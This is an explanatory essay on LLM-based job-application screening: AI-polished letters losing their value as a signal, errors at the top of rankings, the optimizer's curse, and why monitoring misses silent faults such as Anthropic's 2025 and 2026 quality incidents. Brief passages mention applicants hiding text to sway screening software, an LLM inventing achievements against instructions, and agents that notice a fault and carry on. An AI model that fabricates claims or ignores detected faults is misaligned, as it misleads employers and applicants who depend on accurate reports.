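The best evidence on applicants' ability to do the work comes from Freelancer.com, where people bid for short, remote jobs. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. Each application had a price and a short letter. They used an LLM to grade the letters on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had read the job details and avoided stock phrases. The total score ran from 0 to 18, with extra weight on tailoring to the job. They set the tailoring part to zero if the worker had copied the letter almost word for word from an earlier application.

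Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26. Among hired workers, each extra point on the letter's score was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Much of that link came from effort, which Galdin and Silbert measured as the time between opening the advertisement and applying. Workers who spent longer wrote more tailored letters and were also more likely to complete the job well. Applicants spent only about a minute and a half on average, so a tool could make the letters worthless as a signal by saving a small amount of work.

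The site added its own AI writing tool in April 2023. In the last four months of the data, starting in late March 2024, the average letter scored 7.50, up from 5.16 before ChatGPT, and letters written with the site's tool averaged 11.88. The scores no longer predicted which of the hired workers would earn five stars. The later sample has only 1,659 hired workers, but that is enough to rule out a link nearly as strong as the earlier one. Time spent on the application still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see how long an applicant had spent and could no longer infer it from the letter.

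As in the payroll example, the average rose while the score lost its meaning. The standard deviation of the letters' scores also grew, from 2.96 to 4.63, partly because only some workers used AI. An employer who checks only whether the scores still vary would therefore miss the problem.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated what would happen if letters carried no information and employers had to rely on price and visible facts such as a worker's reputation and country. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Visible facts explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, and the better workers tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage when price mattered more.

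These percentages describe a simulated extreme case, not an observed change, and the model was built on data from before ChatGPT. The researchers also inferred workers' ability from their prices and effort rather than testing it. Employers in the simulation gained overall, by less than 1%, because the weaker workers they hired were cheaper. An employer who pays a fixed salary for a payroll accountant would not get that saving.

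### Readers who adapt and scores that do not

The employers on Freelancer.com read the letters themselves and noticed the change. By 2024, they valued a one-standard-deviation increase in a letter's score at only about $15.

Cui and colleagues used 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs to study the launch of the site's writing tool. They used TF-IDF to measure how closely a letter matched the advertisement's keywords. This method gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text and rare in others, so in a payroll advertisement "payroll" would count for a lot and "the" for almost nothing. The method then compares the two texts by cosine similarity, and a simple screening program could score letters the same way.

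Using the tool raised a letter's keyword match by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers whose earlier letters had matched poorly gained the most. After the tool launched, the correlation between the keyword match and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had been written with it. People who still tailored their letters by hand therefore got less credit for doing so. Employers gave more weight to workers' records on the site, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage.

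A program with fixed weights would not have made this adjustment. It would have kept giving higher scores for keywords, and might even have ranked AI-assisted letters higher when workers had edited them less. Galdin and Silbert found that when workers used the site's tool, those who spent more time on an application submitted letters with lower tailoring scores. Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent longer editing the tool's draft were more likely to be offered the job. The two papers measure time differently, but together they suggest that a tailoring score can rank an unedited draft above one that a careful worker has improved.

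Some evidence also suggests that the harm has been limited so far. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rates of hiring or job completion after the launch, though they call this a preliminary result that may not hold in the long run. *Labor market signals* (2026), which reports two field experiments with cover letters, found that LLMs improved weak applicants' letters most but did not bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. People chose whom to contact in both studies, so the results do not show how a keyword filter or an LLM would have ranked the same applicants.

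People do not always adapt well to applications written with AI either. Cowgill and two colleagues ran an experiment on whether hiring managers can still recognize expertise in them (Columbia Business School, 2025). According to Cui and colleagues, the experiment showed that generative AI can make screening less accurate.

### Polishing, matching and inventing

Some changes in wording affect an applicant's ranking much more than others. An applicant who "ran monthly salaries for 400 staff" might polish that line to "managed monthly salaries for a staff of 400" without changing the facts. A keyword filter would still give her no credit for payroll, because neither version contains the word.

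She might instead match the advertisement and write "ran payroll for 400 staff", which is just as true and corrects the filter's earlier mistake. But the applicant who once attended a payroll webinar can also list "payroll" as a skill, and a keyword filter gives both of them credit for the word. An LLM that reads the surrounding text is more likely to detect that only she describes doing the work.

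That advantage disappears if he falsely claims that he also "ran payroll for 400 staff". Both applications then contain the same claim, and no program that reads only the text can tell which one is true. It may catch a careless lie, such as a payroll job that overlaps with full-time study in another country, but a writing tool can help make the story consistent. Some applicants also try to influence the software with text hidden from human readers.

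When applicants use AI to polish their writing, it can add invented claims they didn't intend. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the original summary mentions 20 years of customer service and a wish to contribute to the company's success. Llama 3.2 1B was instructed not to add any achievements, but its version claimed experience in "driving business growth". An applicant in a hurry could easily submit that without noticing the new claim.

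Cui and colleagues say that detectors of AI-written text are unreliable, but even reliable ones would not solve the problem. A suitable accountant may use AI to describe her real experience, and an unsuitable one may lie without using AI. To find out whether an applicant has run a payroll, the employer has to look beyond the application, for example by calling a former employer or asking the applicant to process a small sample payroll.

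## Why errors gather at the top of a ranking

Few employers can give 1,000 applicants a sample payroll to process or call all their former managers. Most check only the people on the short list and trust the score for everyone else. A very small number of wrong scores can decide who is on that list.

### Ten wrong scores in a thousand

Suppose the scores for the payroll vacancy are perfect apart from one fault, which gives 10 of the 1,000 applicants full marks whatever their résumés contain. The other 990 scores are right, so the software is 99% accurate. But the short list has ten places, and the ten applicants with faulty scores take all of them. If the fault affects applicants at random, each of those ten has a 5% chance of being suitable, the same as the share among all applicants. The list then contains 0.5 suitable people on average, as it would if the employer had picked ten applicants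 at random.

The damage depends on where the fault places applicants in the ranking. In every row of the table below, 10 of the 1,000 scores are wrong. The correct scores would rank all 50 suitable applicants above everyone else.

| What the fault does to the ten applicants | Faulty scores on the short list | Suitable people on it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them the highest score | 10 | 0.5 |
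| Gives them a random place in the ranking | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Gives them the lowest score | 0 | 10 |

The 99% accuracy figure applies equally to all three rows. In the middle of the ranking, there are hundreds of correct scores for each faulty one. At the top, ten faulty scores can outnumber the correct ones, because few applicants deserve to be there.

Even a comparison with the correct ranking hardly reveals the first fault if it covers all 1,000 places. Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings of n people agree. If d is the number of places by which each person moves, it is

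ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The ten lucky applicants move up by about 500 places on average, and nobody else moves down by more than ten. The squares of these changes in rank add up to about 3.4 million, which gives a correlation of 0.98. The short list is no better than chance, even though most people would call that correlation excellent agreement.

### When every score is slightly wrong

A typical score is only somewhat too high or too low. The employer wants to know how many suitable people still reach the top ten despite these errors.

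Let S be an applicant's score and T her true suitability, each measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. Suppose that both follow a bell curve and that their correlation is r. If the short list takes everyone who scores above a cut-off c, the average suitability of the people on it is

E(T | S > c) = r × φ(c) / p

where p is the share of applicants above the cut-off and φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. Ten places for 1,000 applicants means p = 0.01, so c = 2.326 and φ(c) = 0.0267. The people on the short list are therefore 2.67 × r standard deviations more suitable than the average applicant.

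To find how many of them are suitable, the calculation needs a bar. If 5% of applicants are suitable, the bar is T = 1.645, the level that 5% of a bell curve exceeds. Among applicants with the same score s, suitability averages rs and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so the chance that one of them clears the bar is

P(T > 1.645 | S = s) = 1 − Φ((1.645 − rs) / √(1 − r²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. Take r = 0.6 and an applicant with a score of 2.6, who would be near the middle of the short list. Her expected suitability is 0.6 × 2.6 = 1.56, and the standard deviation is 0.8. The bar is (1.645 − 1.56) / 0.8 ≈ 0.11 standard deviations above what the employer should expect of her, so she has a 46% chance of being suitable.

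The last step is to average this chance over everyone on the list:

suitable share = (1 / 0.01) × ∫ P(T > 1.645 | S = s) φ(s) ds, for s from 2.326 upward

This integral has no simple solution, but a computer or a patient person with a table of the bell curve can evaluate it.

| Correlation r | Average suitability of the top 1% | Suitable share of the top 1% | Suitable share of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
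| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 19% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 1.60 | 48% | 31% |

With a correlation of 0.3, which is about what psychologists now report for cognitive ability tests, roughly two people on a list of ten would be suitable. With a correlation of 0.6, which would be remarkably good for any selection method, more than half of the people on the list would still be unable to do the job to the employer's standard.

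The last column comes from *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939), which has tables that employers can use without computing the integral. The tables give the share of selected applicants who should turn out satisfactory, based on the share of employees who are satisfactory, the share of applicants to be selected and the test's correlation with performance. The lowest selection rate in the tables is 5%, perhaps because few employers in 1939 expected to choose one applicant in a hundred.

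Taylor and Russell estimated the share of satisfactory applicants from the present workforce, assuming that the two groups are alike. That is doubtful for an online vacancy, where many applicants would never have been hired. If 80% of an employer's current accountants are satisfactory, the share among its applicants is probably lower, so the employer should not use 80% in the Taylor-Russell tables.

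### Why the leading candidate disappoints

The recruiter also sees the scores themselves, and the ones at the top are usually too high.

Suppose each score estimates, in points, how well the applicant would do the job. The true values have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 6. The software's error is unrelated to the true value and has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10, and their correlation with the true values is 6/10 = 0.6. The scores are unbiased, since an applicant whose true value is 70 is as likely to get 65 as 75.

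The recruiter interviews the ten people on the short list, whose scores average 87 but whose true values average only 70. They got there partly by being good and partly by being lucky, while equally good applicants with bad luck rank around 200th.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, studied this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the recommended option disappoints on average even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof, which works for applicants too. Let A be the applicant with the highest score and B the one who is truly best, who may be the same person. Then

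score(A) − true(A) ≥ score(A) − true(B) ≥ score(B) − true(B)

B's true value is at least as high as A's, and A's score is at least as high as B's, so the error in A's score (score minus true value) is at least as large as the error in B's. B's error averages zero because nobody picked B for having a high score. On average, then, A's score is too high or at best exactly right.

The top-ranked applicant is overestimated less when the applicants differ clearly, because the best one then ranks first on merit more often. If three options are equally good, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average excess is still 0.54, even though the best option ranks first 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler first reported 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure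 after a reader found an error in their simulation.

If all scores are equally noisy, the applicant with the highest score is still the best choice, but the employer should expect that score to overstate how suitable the applicant is. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who worked on the same problem independently, stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision wrong.

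The usual remedy is to pull each score towards the average, by more if the scores are noisier. In the example, 36% of the variation in scores is real (6² / 10²), so the best estimate of an applicant's true value is

60 + 0.36 × (score − 60)

Correcting for noise lowers a score of 92 to about 72. The correction doesn't change the order of candidates as long as every score is equally noisy. Often some scores are noisier than others, for instance because one résumé describes each job in detail and another has only a few vague lines. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) models an employer who allows for this by selecting on expected quality instead of the raw score.

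Suppose Ann scores 92 on a vague résumé and Ben scores 88 on a detailed one, and the standard deviation of the error is 12 for scores like Ann's and 4 for scores like Ben's. The share of the variation that reflects real differences between candidates is 36 / (36 + 144) = 0.20 for scores like Ann's and 36 / (36 + 16) ≈ 0.69 for scores like Ben's. Ann's corrected estimate is 66 and Ben's is 79. A ranking by raw score still puts Ann first, and over many vacancies it will fill the top places with the candidates the software has the least information about.

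Ben-Haim's notes raise the problem of where to get the numbers for the correction. An employer would have to know how much true suitability varies and how large the errors are, and both require independent knowledge of who is suitable. Without that knowledge, the employer can expect the top scores to be too high but can't tell by how much.

### What more applicants do

If a fault gives full marks to 1% of applicants, it fills more of a ten-person shortlist as more people apply. It takes up one place when there are 100 applicants, five when there are 500, and all ten when there are 1,000. An employer who tests the software on small vacancies might therefore find an occasional unexpected candidate on a shortlist and reasonably conclude that the problem is minor.

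The optimizer's curse also grows with the number of applicants. If all the applicants are equally good, the highest score exceeds that applicant's true quality by about 1.5 standard deviations of the scoring error with ten applicants, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

With ordinary noise, the effect of a larger pool is more complicated, because the pool also contains more excellent people. If 10,000 people like the original 1,000 applied for the payroll job, a score with r = 0.6 would produce a short list that was 68% suitable instead of 48%. The curse would still be worse, because the scores would overstate the candidates' true value by more. The average score on the list would rise to about 94, while the average true value would rise only from 70 to 72.

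This assumes that the extra applicants are as good as the rest, but many may not be when applying takes a few seconds. In the earlier example of applicants who wrote their own applications, the top ten of 1,000 contained 8.5 suitable people on average. If another 4,000 unsuitable people apply and nothing else changes, the average drops to about 6.1. Only a tiny share of the newcomers score well, but there are enough of them for a few to reach the top ten.

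Search engines provide some evidence of the same problem outside hiring. Many find documents with a method that needs little computation, then score them again with a reranker, a model that needs more. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, found that the best rerankers improved the results at first as they scored more documents, but that the benefit gradually declined and could turn into harm beyond a certain number. One possible explanation is that each extra document is another chance for a wrongly high score. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) found that the gains leveled off or reversed after about 30 documents on one benchmark and 40 on another. It suggests that putting so many documents into one prompt may have overloaded the model, which wouldn't happen to a product that scores each résumé separately.

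### Ties, and the difference between 92 and 91

A score can also fail to distinguish between the top applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) tested a hiring model called Match Score, whose scores run from 1 to 5. If a product used only whole numbers on such a scale, dozens of the 1,000 applicants would probably get a 5.

A scale with more steps doesn't help if the model uses only a few of them. In *You're Hired* (2026), an LLM interviewed ten AI models as candidates and gave each one either 9 or 9.5 out of 10, although their answers visibly differed in quality. To address this, the researchers showed the interviewer all the transcripts side by side and forbade identical scores unless the answers were truly indistinguishable. That may recover real differences, but an LLM told to find differences may also invent them. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of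 LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), which had an LLM score academic articles, explains that the narrower the range of scores, the larger the true difference between two texts has to be before it shows up in their scores.

Suppose the payroll software's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with suitability, but the software gives the same top score to the best 50 applicants. By Taylor and Russell's table, 31% of that group are suitable. The short list is an arbitrary ten of the 50, so it contains 3.1 suitable people on average. If the software had kept the finer differences between their scores, the average would have been 4.8.

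The order of the 50 tied candidates may be an accident of how the software stores them. *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking* (Lin and Yang, 2018) describes how this happens in Lucene, an open-source search engine that breaks ties by an internal number each document receives when the index is built. Because several processes build the index at once, a document can get a different number when the index is rebuilt, and tied documents then change places unpredictably. In a hiring product with a similar design, rebuilding the database could change the short list even if the applications and the model stayed the same. Breaking ties by upload time would be just as arbitrary, but it would be repeatable.

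*Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026) measured how much the choice of tie-breaking rule can affect results, using data on films and Amazon products. It used NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items appear near the top of the first ten. When many scores were tied, replacing the input order with an arbitrary but fixed order changed the result by about 0.55 to 0.68, more than half the scale. When few were tied, the result barely changed. If ties are left in input order and a developer's test file happens to list the good candidates first, a system that gives every candidate the same score could therefore get an excellent result.

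Two rankings can be highly correlated and still produce very different short lists. *Street-Level AI* (2025) ranked households by assessment scores, broke the ties at random ten times, and found that the correlation between any two of the resulting rankings stayed above 0.98. That is good evidence about the order as a whole, but little evidence about a short list. If the payroll software reshuffled its 50 tied applicants and moved nobody else, the two rankings would have a correlation of 0.9999, but the two short lists would share an average of two names out of ten.

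Scores without ties can be just as arbitrary. In the example with true values and errors, suppose one applicant scores 92 and another 91. Their expected true values differ by 0.36 × 1 = 0.36 points. Each true value could easily be 4.8 points higher or lower than expected, so the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2 ≈ 6.8. The chance that the applicant with 92 is really the better one is

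Φ(0.36 / 6.8) ≈ 52%

A recruiter could be 90% sure only if the scores were about 24 points apart, and gaps that large don't occur within a short list. Applicants near the cut-off also tend to have similar qualifications, and Castleman and colleagues found that LLMs had the most trouble choosing between similar résumés.

Scoring the same résumé repeatedly reveals part of this uncertainty. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, a fast and fairly consistent version of ChatGPT gave a finance résumé an average score of 91.8, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With that much variation, the scores of two equally good applicants would differ by a point or more about 64% of the time.

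Other models appear steadier. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that scores changed by less than one point on average between runs, and calls this broadly consistent. But the scores were whole numbers, and the models' overall averages lay between 2.42 and 4.40. When most applicants' scores are so close together, a one-point change can move an applicant past hundreds of others.

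### When a weak score is still worth having

Psychologists in Taylor and Russell's time often judged a test by a formula that rated a correlation of 0.5 as only 13% as good as a perfect one. Taylor and Russell thought this was far too pessimistic. Their tables show that a weak test becomes more useful as the employer becomes more selective. If half of all applicants are satisfactory and the employer takes the top 30% on a test with r = 0.5, then 74% of those selected will be satisfactory. Taking only the top 10% raises this to 84%.

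The same holds for the payroll vacancy, where a score with r = 0.3 puts 1.9 suitable people on the short list on average, compared with 0.5 for random choice. An employer who can interview only ten people is better off using such a score than choosing at random or taking the first ten applications to arrive.

Whether this argument works depends on the errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the mathematics in connection with training language models, but two of their theorems apply to anything that selects on a score. Write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X an error independent of it, and keep only cases where U exceeds a threshold t. If very large errors are sufficiently rare, as they are on a bell curve, and V has no upper limit, then the average true value of the selected cases grows without limit as t rises. But if the errors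 are heavy-tailed, so that extreme ones are not especially rare, and extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors, then

E(V | X + V ≥ t) → E(V)

as t rises. Being extremely selective then achieves nothing, because almost everyone who passes does so through a huge error.

A score with heavy-tailed errors can still be useful at moderate thresholds. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, about half of them highly skilled, whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck followed a heavy-tailed distribution and each firm kept the luck it started with, the share rose at first and then fell back to nearly half. An employer whose score has heavy-tailed errors might do better to choose ten candidates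 at random from the top 100 than to take the top ten.

The decline disappeared when the firms drew new luck in each period, even from the heavy-tailed distribution. A second assessment therefore helps if its errors are independent of the first one's errors. Running the same résumé through the same faulty extraction step again doesn't help, because it repeats any error in the applicant's favor.

Real scores can have both kinds of error at once. Suppose a fault puts some unsuitable applicants at the top of the payroll ranking, and the highest-scoring other applicants fill the remaining places. If r = 0.6 and three entries are faulty, about 3.6 of the ten people are suitable on average, down from 4.8 without the fault. The list still beats random choice with nine faulty entries, because the one remaining person has a 68% chance of being suitable and a random list has 0.5 suitable people on average.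 If r = 0.3, the list beats random choice with up to seven faulty entries.

Kwa and colleagues also warn that their favorable result holds only if errors are independent of true value, and they think this is often not the case in practice. The generous default for an empty payroll field violates this condition because it adds the most points to people who have never run a payroll. If ten of these applicants reach the top, nobody on the short list is suitable, and the employer would have done better with the lottery.

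## Why monitoring does not notice

Companies that run software as a service monitor it day and night, and their systems alert an engineer within minutes if it stops responding. But these monitors mostly check that the service responds, so a hiring system can promptly return a short list worse than a random one without triggering an alert.

### What the monitors record

One night, the software for the payroll vacancy scored 1,000 applications against a two-year-old job description. The table shows what five common monitors would have reported.

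| Monitor | A fault it can catch | What it recorded that night |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | The scoring service stops answering | The service answered every request |
| Response time | A server has too much work | Reading the old job description took as long as reading the new one |
| Error codes | A request fails | The software used its saved copy, so every request succeeded |
| Volume | Applications go missing | 1,000 applications went in and 1,000 scores came out |
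| Valid format | A score is missing or out of range | Every score was a number from 0 to 100 |

Microsoft's monitors work in much the same way, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). They track measures such as processor use and response time, or rely on heartbeats like the one in the Azure case. One monitor raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour.

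Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of them, and automated monitors caught the rest. For other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. The gap may shrink as the generative AI services mature, since almost half were still in development or preview. But the researchers also note that Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and that users were often the ones to report bad content. Neither percentage includes incidents that nobody noticed.

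Ordinary maintenance can cause this kind of fault. Yan (2020), in *6 Little-Known Challenges After Deploying Machine Learning*, imagines a web team that changes the options on a form from "male" and "female" to "Male" and "Female". The model's software doesn't recognize the new spellings and treats them as missing values. The system keeps running, but its predictions get worse. The same could happen if an application form renamed "Payroll" to "Payroll and benefits". A monitor that counted missing values would catch the problem, if someone had set one up.

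### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A navigation app's prediction of a 40-minute drive can be checked within the hour, but an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done and may need a year to judge the person it hired. If she does badly, her manager will probably blame her or the interview, because few managers remember a program's score from a year earlier.

Suppose that 70% of an employer's hires used to succeed and a fault in the ranking cuts this to 50%. To detect the fall, the employer compares a group of hires from before the fault with an equally large group from after it. If it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power, each group needs about

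n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

hires. An employer that hires 20 people a year needs four and a half years of new data, plus another year if it judges people after their first twelve months. A fall from 70% to 60% would take about 353 hires in each group, or nearly 18 years.

A vendor could do this much faster by pooling its customers' results. With 100 such employers, it would have 90 new hires in about two and a half weeks, though it would still have to wait for their managers' judgments. The employers would also have to share those judgments and define success in the same way. The pooled figures could also hide a fault that affected only one employer.

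The success rate may not fall at all if the interviews are good, because the employer can still hire one of the few suitable people on a bad short list, as it did in the payroll example.

Interview results are a quicker signal. At ten interviews per vacancy, the same employer holds 200 a year. Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 40% to 20% takes about 78 interviews before the fall and 78 after it, and the second 78 take roughly five months. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the interviews as independent, although ten come from each short list. Interviewers who meet only weak candidates may also lower their standards without noticing, which would keep the pass rate up.

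Missing outcomes hinder monitoring outside hiring too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found that unavailable ground truth was one of the two most discussed obstacles to detecting problems. The 91 specialists surveyed for *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) often struggled with declining model performance, and some said that monitoring tools added to their workload.

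### Looking for change

When outcomes are missing, developers can at least check for drift, a change over time in the applications, the job or the model that makes earlier test results out of date. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an influential early comparison of detection methods. The method that did best overall uses the model's own outputs, so a hiring product could apply it to the scores it already produces.

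The developers first save the scores of, say, 1,000 applications from a period when they trusted the system. Later they collect the scores of 1,000 new applications. For every possible score z, they work out what share of the old scores is at or below z, written F_old(z), and do the same for the new ones. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

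The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples of scores. With 1,000 applications in each sample, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.061 only 5% of the time, so a larger gap triggers an alarm. If the model gives separate scores for accounting, payroll and software skills, the developers test each one and divide the 5% by three, because running three tests creates three chances of a false alarm.

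The test would easily have detected the year when all the payroll applicants started using the same writing tool. About 95% of the old scores were 70 or below, compared with 2% of the new ones, a gap of 0.93. The developers would have learned that something had changed, but not that the number of suitable people in the top ten had fallen from 8.5 to 1.3.

Changes in data are harder to detect when they are small or when few samples are available. Rabanser and colleagues altered sets of images in various ways and measured how often each method detected the change. The best method detected 47% of the changes from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. With 1,000 images, it detected 54% of the changes that affected only a tenth of the images.

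An even smaller fault can fill a ten-person short list. Giving full marks to ten of 1,000 applicants changes F(z) by at most 0.01, far below the 0.061 needed for an alarm. A gap of 0.01 would be significant only with about 37,000 applications in each sample. Counting perfect scores would reveal this fault much sooner, but it would not reveal one that gave the ten applicants a range of believable high scores.

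Drift detection also can't find a fault that was there from the start. The model that learned to give higher scores to applicants from large accounting firms will give them the same advantage next year. The old and new scores will match because the reference sample came from the same faulty model.

A change in the applications does not necessarily make the decisions worse. In one of the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The method correctly reported a difference, but the model recognized the objects as accurately as before. Hiring decisions can also get worse while the applications stay the same, if the job changes. If the employer starts paying staff in three countries, some accountants who were suitable last year no longer are, even though their applications and scores look the same.

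### Telling harmful change from harmless change

To find out whether a change was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggested having someone label the new cases that looked least like the old ones, then comparing the model's answers with those labels. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the cases in the sample. For a hiring product, an expert would assess some of the most unusual new applicants.

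Later methods aim to raise an alarm only when performance suffers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method designed to avoid raising alarms during harmless changes. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes and raises an alarm when it can't adapt. It also helps diagnose whether the change is in the cases or in the link between cases and outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) limits the chance of a false alarm while aiming to detect real harm quickly.

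*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, proves that the loss of accuracy depends only on how many cases move into the region where the model makes mistakes. No statistic calculated without labels can locate that region. The paper's drift test gave false alarms on four harmless changes, including one in data on credit defaults.

The researchers then added a second test, based on the model's confidence, and raised an alarm only when both tests were triggered. On average, this increased the share of harmless cases that raised no alarm from 50% to 83%. But if the model is overconfident, the second test would also block true alarms, and LLMs that compare texts can be almost as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

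### Percentiles that never change

Some products show recruiters a percentile instead of the model's raw score, which makes it easier to compare applicants for different jobs. If a vacancy has n applicants and no two have the same score, an applicant's percentile is

100 × (number of applicants with a lower score + ½) / n

With 1,000 applicants, the lowest percentile is always 0.05, the highest 99.95, and the average 50. The top ten always fall between 99.05 and 99.95. These figures are the same whether the model is perfect or scores people at random.

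A drift test on percentiles is therefore useless. In the writing-tool example, the average raw score rose from 60.5 to 80.1, but the average percentile was 50 in both years, and D would be exactly zero. The developers can avoid the problem by monitoring the raw scores, but an employer that receives only percentiles can't.

### When the supplier changes the model

Many hiring products send each application to another company's LLM through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests to another. The model can change without the employer or the hiring product's vendor doing anything. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that users have no guarantee against this, and that providers often change models without notice, for example to improve safety or cut costs.

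*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to look for such changes. The researchers sent a model the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers collected several replies from each of two periods and tested whether the average probabilities differed by more than chance would explain. In tests on models they had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking one model hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

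Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which programs reach particular models, every hour for more than four months. The six providers with the highest rates of change had 36 likely changes in a combined 31 years of tracking, or slightly more than one per endpoint per year. They could not confirm these changes, and their method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. The method also works only if the API returns the probabilities, as 23% of the endpoints did on OpenRouter, a widely used gateway to LLMs.

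A confirmed change may matter little to an employer or a great deal. If a new version of the model produces the same spread of scores as the old one, but the scores' correlation with suitability drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the suitable share of the ten-person short list falls from 48% to 19%. Every monitor and drift test on the scores still gives the same result as before.

### Three faults at Anthropic

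Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how a provider can miss a fall in quality. Three overlapping faults affected Claude, the company's family of LLMs. On August 5, 2025, the company's software began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 25, a faulty configuration began to put odd characters in some answers, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of a reply to an English question. New code released around the same time triggered a third fault, which sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the model's options.

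On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the first fault far more common. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Some users saw bad answers or obvious errors in code, while others saw nothing unusual.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and began investigating only late that month. It fixed the first fault on September 4 and had installed the fix on all platforms by September 18, 44 days after the fault began. Anthropic announced on September 12 in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

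Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks and spot checks, then releases them to a small group first. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand and that bugs alone were responsible.

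The postmortem does not mention hiring, but if a screening product had been using Sonnet 4 in early August, about eight of every 1,000 applications would have gone to the wrong servers, and about 160 of every 1,000 in the worst hour. Programmers complained because they could see that their code was broken, but an employer who saw a score of 71 would have had no way of knowing that it should have been 84.

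It happened again in 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new wave of complaints to three changes. On March 4, Anthropic made the model faster by reducing the amount of reasoning it did by default. On March 26, it released an update meant to clear the model's old reasoning once after an hour's break, but a bug cleared it at every later step, which made Claude seem forgetful. On April 16, it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

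The first change was a deliberate compromise that Anthropic had told users about. Testing did not catch the problems with the other two. The bug passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Weeks of internal tests showed no decline from the word limit, and a 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of evaluations run after the complaints.

These changes did not reach the API, so they would not have affected a hiring product that called the model directly. But hiring vendors add their own instructions and settings to a model, as Anthropic did for Claude Code. A vendor that asked the model for shorter reasons to save money could make its scores less accurate, and tracking the underlying model would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

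### How often anyone notices

Some developers now use LLMs to watch for errors, or build agents, which are LLMs that use other software to complete a task. Recent experiments suggest that these LLMs often miss a fault that produces no error message, or detect it and continue anyway.

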